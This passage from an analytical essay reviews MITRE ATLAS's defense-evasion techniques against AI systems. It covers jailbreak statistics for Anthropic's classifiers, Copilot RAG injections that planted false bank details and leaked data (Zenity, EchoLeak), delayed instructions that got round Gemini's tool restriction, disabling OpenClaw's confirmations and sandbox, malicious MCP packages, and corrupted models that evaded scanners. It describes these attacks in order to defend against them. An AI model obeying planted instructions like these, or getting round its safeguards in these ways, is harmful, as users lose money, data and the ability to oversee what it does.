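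MITRE also assigns tactics inconsistently. The jailbreak in CS0046 was meant to make Claude run a destructive command, which should put it under Privilege Escalation, but MITRE labels it Defense Evasion.

### How well do the defences hold?

ATLAS links four mitigations to LLM Jailbreak: filters, written guidelines for the model, safety training, and regular attacks by the defender's own testers. MITRE gives no measurements for any of them. ATLAS doesn't link limits on an agent's tools to LLM Jailbreak, although such a limit fixed the fault in Claude Code. It links them to a different technique, AI Agent Tool Invocation.

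Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements of filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and prohibited subjects, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. They had a language model generate many examples of each and trained two classifiers on them, one for requests and one for answers. The answer classifier checks each answer as the guarded model writes it and can stop it partway through.

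They then invited outsiders to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that would get the model to answer all ten prohibited questions. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. However, this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A revised version of the classifiers was much less restrictive, raising refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. Running the model with them took about 24% more computation. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. When Anthropic opened a public challenge in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

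A rate of 4.4% is low for a single attempt but less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.044)^*n*

which is about 89% for 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may keep making the same mistake, so this is only a rough guide. It does show why providers need to notice repeated failures and act on them, and why a supply of stolen accounts is so useful to an attacker.

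Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. The system checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a harmful answer can look harmless on its own. A quick check covers all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a slower classifier. The system refused about 0.05% of real traffic.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to defeat a safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These figures are a year old, and both the models and the tools for attacking them have improved since.

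When Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, it warned that they might not prevent every universal jailbreak and recommended using other defences alongside them.

Good filters generally seem to make dangerous knowledge much harder to extract, but not impossible. These tests provide much less evidence about planted instructions, because they involved people asking a model for prohibited information rather than emails telling an agent to misuse its tools.

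For agents, it is safer to assume that some jailbreaks will succeed and to limit the damage they can do. Microsoft recommends that an agent never combine three things: reading text from strangers, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers and apply labels, but it can usually do both without access to the project's other passwords and keys.

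## How do the other listed techniques hide an attack?

Attackers use the remaining thirteen techniques mainly to deceive the user, bypass an agent's restrictions, make a harmful package look legitimate, or evade an ordinary scanner. Many attacks combine several of them.

### Deceiving the user

Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot answer questions about a company by searching its emails and documents and giving the best matches to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An outsider can add text to the collection that the assistant searches by emailing an employee.

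In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity used such an email to make Copilot give out false bank details. MITRE describes the attack in fourteen steps. The researchers found that Copilot indexed every incoming email, even those the recipient never opened. They questioned Copilot and learned how it marked extracts from documents before passing them to the model. They then wrote an email to match a question about a supplier's bank details, and refined it by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot.

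Three of the steps count as Defense Evasion. The researchers disguised the malicious part of the email so that the recipient would not notice it (LLM Prompt Obfuscation). They imitated Copilot's markers, so the model mistook part of the email for an extract from a real document (False RAG Entry Injection). They made Copilot ignore its other sources and cite the email in its usual format, so the user saw an ordinary-looking answer with a reference (Citations).

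A user who trusted that answer could have wired money to an attacker. Checking the sender of the cited email might have exposed the fraud, but many people assume that an answer with a citation doesn't need checking. The false entry is also harder to remove, because it exists only as text inside a real email that an administrator has to find first.

EchoLeak, a 2025 exercise by Aim Security, also began with an email to a Copilot user, but here the researchers wanted Copilot to leave the email out of its references. They worded their instructions as ordinary business text, partly to get past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. When Copilot retrieved the email to answer a later question from the user, it put confidential data into the web address of an image. The user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the researchers. The user did not have to open the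 email or click a link. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that real attackers used it.

Attackers can also hide what an agent is doing from the user who is supposed to approve its actions. In a 2025 exercise against the coding assistant Cursor, the assistant asked the user before running a command, but the researchers had encoded the command so that its purpose was hard to see. In the attack on coding assistants through a shared settings file, the planted text made the assistant leave its changes out of its replies. MITRE classifies this omission as LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation.

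Attackers use Manipulate User LLM Chat History to hide evidence of an attack. In AIKatz, a 2025 exercise, researchers at Lumia Security started with access to a victim's computer and extracted login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop applications. With a token, an attacker could read the victim's conversations, add prompts to them, and edit or delete messages. Many of these applications load a conversation's history only once, when the user opens the conversation, so an added prompt might never appear on the screen.

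The companies did not treat AIKatz as a flaw they needed to fix. Anthropic closed the report because the attack was local, Microsoft said it crossed no security boundary, and OpenAI said any patch was up to Microsoft. Their position is reasonable in that someone who controls a computer can already do a great deal of harm. But the token also gives access to conversations and files stored with the AI provider, which may be more revealing than anything on the computer.

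The ATLAS mitigation that best fits the Copilot attacks is Generative AI Guardrails, which includes filtering retrieved documents for untrusted sources and hidden instructions, and checking answers against trusted material. The second check would have caught the false bank details only if Copilot did not treat incoming email as trusted. For chat histories, Memory Hardening includes recording the source of every change and keeping earlier versions. An edit made with a stolen token would still look like the victim's own, but the company could recover the original messages.

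### Getting round an agent's controls

Google once barred Gemini from using tools that reach private data in the same conversation turn in which it had read untrusted text. In February 2024 the researcher behind the security blog Embrace the Red bypassed this restriction by delaying the attack one turn. The researcher put instructions in a long email, which Gemini read when the user asked about it. The instructions were to take effect only when the user made another request of any kind. By then the restriction no longer applied, and Gemini searched the user's files for a private document and copied its text into the chat.

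MITRE's account ends with the text in the user's own conversation. The exercise therefore showed that the control failed, but an attacker would have needed a further step to steal anything. The technique it illustrates, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, worked again in SafeBreach's calendar-invitation attack on Gemini, published eighteen months later, in which the planted instructions waited for a reply as ordinary as "Thanks".

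ATLAS's mitigation for this problem, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data, is to block automatic tool use, or ask the user first, once untrusted text has entered the model's context (the text the model is working from). Gemini's rule was a version of this that expired too soon. A stricter rule would last as long as the untrusted text stayed in the context. However, an assistant that reads email all day would then be restricted almost constantly, and users who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve.

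Other attackers change the model's settings rather than the model itself. OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands there. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls it unique because it can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. In February 2026 the security company DepthFirst showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer.

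The link opened a page whose script worked in milliseconds:

1. It opened OpenClaw's control page in a way that made the page send its access token to the researchers' server.
2. It exploited a flaw in how OpenClaw handled browser connections, which let an outside website reach a service meant only for the user's own computer. This is Exploitation for Defense Evasion.
3. It logged in with the stolen token and switched off the setting that made OpenClaw ask before running dangerous commands. This is Modify AI Agent Configuration.
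4. It switched off the sandbox and ran commands directly on the computer.

The script in this attack changed settings through OpenClaw's normal controls and did not deceive a language model, so a better-trained model would have made no difference. MITRE labels switching off the confirmations as Defense Evasion but switching off the sandbox as Privilege Escalation, although the script did both the same way. In two other cases, attackers added instructions to an agent's configuration that would keep affecting the agent, and MITRE labels those steps Persistence.

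ATLAS recommends requiring human approval for an agent's consequential actions and isolating its components. OpenClaw had both protections, but anyone with the token could turn them off. In a safer design, the token used for everyday work couldn't change these settings. Fixing the connection flaw would also have blocked this particular attack route.

### Passing as legitimate

In July 2025 Ukraine reported an attack by APT28, a Russian state-backed group. The attackers used a hijacked government email account to pose as a ministry representative (Impersonation) and attached malware named to look like a PDF (Masquerading). Neither trick needed AI, although the malware used a language model to write its commands.

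Impersonation is especially easy when a company has not claimed its own name. Postmark, an email-sending service, had a tool that let AI agents use the service, but had not registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, a large public registry of software packages. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) An unknown attacker registered the name and published working copies of the real tool. Once the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly copied every email to an address they controlled.

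MITRE calls the switch an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull. It works because people usually examine a package most closely before they first install it. By the time of the malicious update, users had seen the tool work. Koi Research reported the attack in September 2025, and it is one of the clearest real incidents in this part of ATLAS. The number of organisations affected is uncertain, because one organisation can account for many downloads. Removing the package from the registry would not have removed it from computers where it was already installed.

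The postmark-mcp attacker waited for real popularity, but attackers can also fake it. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless demonstration on ClawdHub, a site for sharing "skills" (packages of instructions and files for AI agents), and used a script to inflate its download count. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded and run the skill, which contacted O'Reilly's server and warned them about the danger. A malicious version could have stolen their passwords or code. ClawdHub did not show all of a skill's files, so users could not easily have inspected this one before running it.

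Claude Code asked for permission before contacting the server, but O'Reilly had chosen a web address that looked like ClawdHub's own, and users approved the request. There was no comparison with a skill that had few downloads, so it is unclear how much the inflated count mattered. The case fits rather loosely with MITRE's definition of AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation, which emphasises real adoption and an authentic history.

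A reused name can mislead software as well as people. If someone deletes an account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, an attacker may be able to register the old name and upload a malicious model under it. Researchers at Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, showed that model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft could then deliver the attacker's model to customers. The catalogues still used the old reference, so the attacker would not have to persuade anyone.

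Two cases involve deepfakes. In a 2024 exercise, iProov's testers replaced a phone's camera feed with live face-swapped video and passed a financial application's identity check, including its "liveness" detection, which is supposed to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Cato Networks found criminals selling ProKYC, a tool that produces a fake identity document and a matching selfie video for opening fraudulent accounts. MITRE classifies ProKYC as an incident but says the steps in the case describe how a criminal could use the tool, so the case is good evidence that criminals sell such tools but weaker evidence of how often they work.

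Relevant defences in ATLAS include deepfake detection, user training, digital signatures and checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed). Signatures and checksums help against someone who tampers with a package on its way to the user. They would probably not have stopped the postmark-mcp attack, because the package's owner published the malicious update. Installing only reviewed versions would have helped, though it slows updates. An AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a system, would at least let a company check whether it had the bad version.

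### Getting past scanners and analysts

Many AI models are stored as pickle files, which can run code as soon as someone loads them. Hugging Face therefore checks uploads with a program called Picklescan. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Picklescan had not flagged. Their creators appeared to have damaged the files on purpose. Picklescan had to read a whole file to check it, so it could not check the damaged ones. When a user loaded one of these files, the malicious code ran before the loading failed and opened a connection that let the attacker control the computer.

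Hugging Face removed both models and changed Picklescan to catch this trick, which MITRE calls Corrupt AI Model. MITRE names no victims, and the models did not imitate popular ones, so they may not have attracted many downloads. The scanner had let through a file it could not read. In its advice on vulnerability scanning, ATLAS now recommends that scanners be able to handle damaged models. A scanner could also reject any file it cannot read, although this would block some harmless uploads. Neither change makes the format safe, since an attacker may find another way to hide code in it.

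Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion is much older than modern AI. Analysts often run suspicious programs on a simulated computer to see what they do, so malware looks for signs of one, such as the names of analysis tools, and can stop or behave harmlessly if it finds any. ATLAS's example is Skynet, the unfinished malware that also carried a prompt injection for language models. Its author apparently expected it to be examined both in a sandbox and by a language model. ATLAS has no mitigation specifically for malware that recognises a test environment, perhaps because ATT&CK already covers this general security problem.

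### Is the category too broad?

Of the techniques in this section, only LLM Prompt Obfuscation clearly fits the tactic's definition, and only in some cases, such as EchoLeak.

MITRE also leaves the Defense Evasion label off some steps that fit the definition better. In the deepfake cases, as in the tax fraud, it labels fooling the face-recognition model as Initial Access, and only the impersonation that follows as Defense Evasion. In the APT28 attack, it labels the false sender and the misleading file name as Defense Evasion. But it puts the malware's use of a language model to write new commands under AI Attack Staging, even though it says this may make the malware harder to detect.

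Even so, there are good reasons to keep the category broad. A tactic is supposed to describe the attacker's purpose, and Zenity's researchers had the same purpose whether they were hiding their email from its recipient, the model or the user. Dividing the category by technology would also mean that a corrupt model file moved to a different category if Hugging Face added a trained classifier to its scanner, even though the attack had not changed. Some developers already read the tactic broadly. The *Defense evasion* page of OpenClaw's threat model lists two threats, moderation pattern bypass and content wrapper escape. Judging by their names, both concern OpenClaw's own safeguards and not a separate security product.

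The main argument for dividing Defense Evasion is that different people need to fix the problems it covers. Copilot's designers can change how Copilot shows references, but they can't stop a developer from installing a package because it looks popular. A company that has tested its malware detector might believe it has dealt with Defense Evasion when it has dealt with only a small part. A broad category can also cover almost any deception. In the postmark-mcp case, for example, ATLAS applies the label to the first step, when the attacker published a harmless package and there was nothing yet to detect.

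Dividing these techniques into stealth and impairment, as ATT&CK does, would help only partly, because a misleading reference would still be in the same group as malware that hides from analysts.

It might be better to keep the category, correct its definition, and record who or what the attacker deceived at each step. One record per technique would not be enough, because the same technique can deceive different targets. Prompt obfuscation hid text from an email's recipient in the Zenity exercise, from a classifier in EchoLeak, and from a user approving a command in Cursor. With these records, a company could find the attacks that got past a human approver and check whether its own approval screens show enough for someone to know when to refuse.
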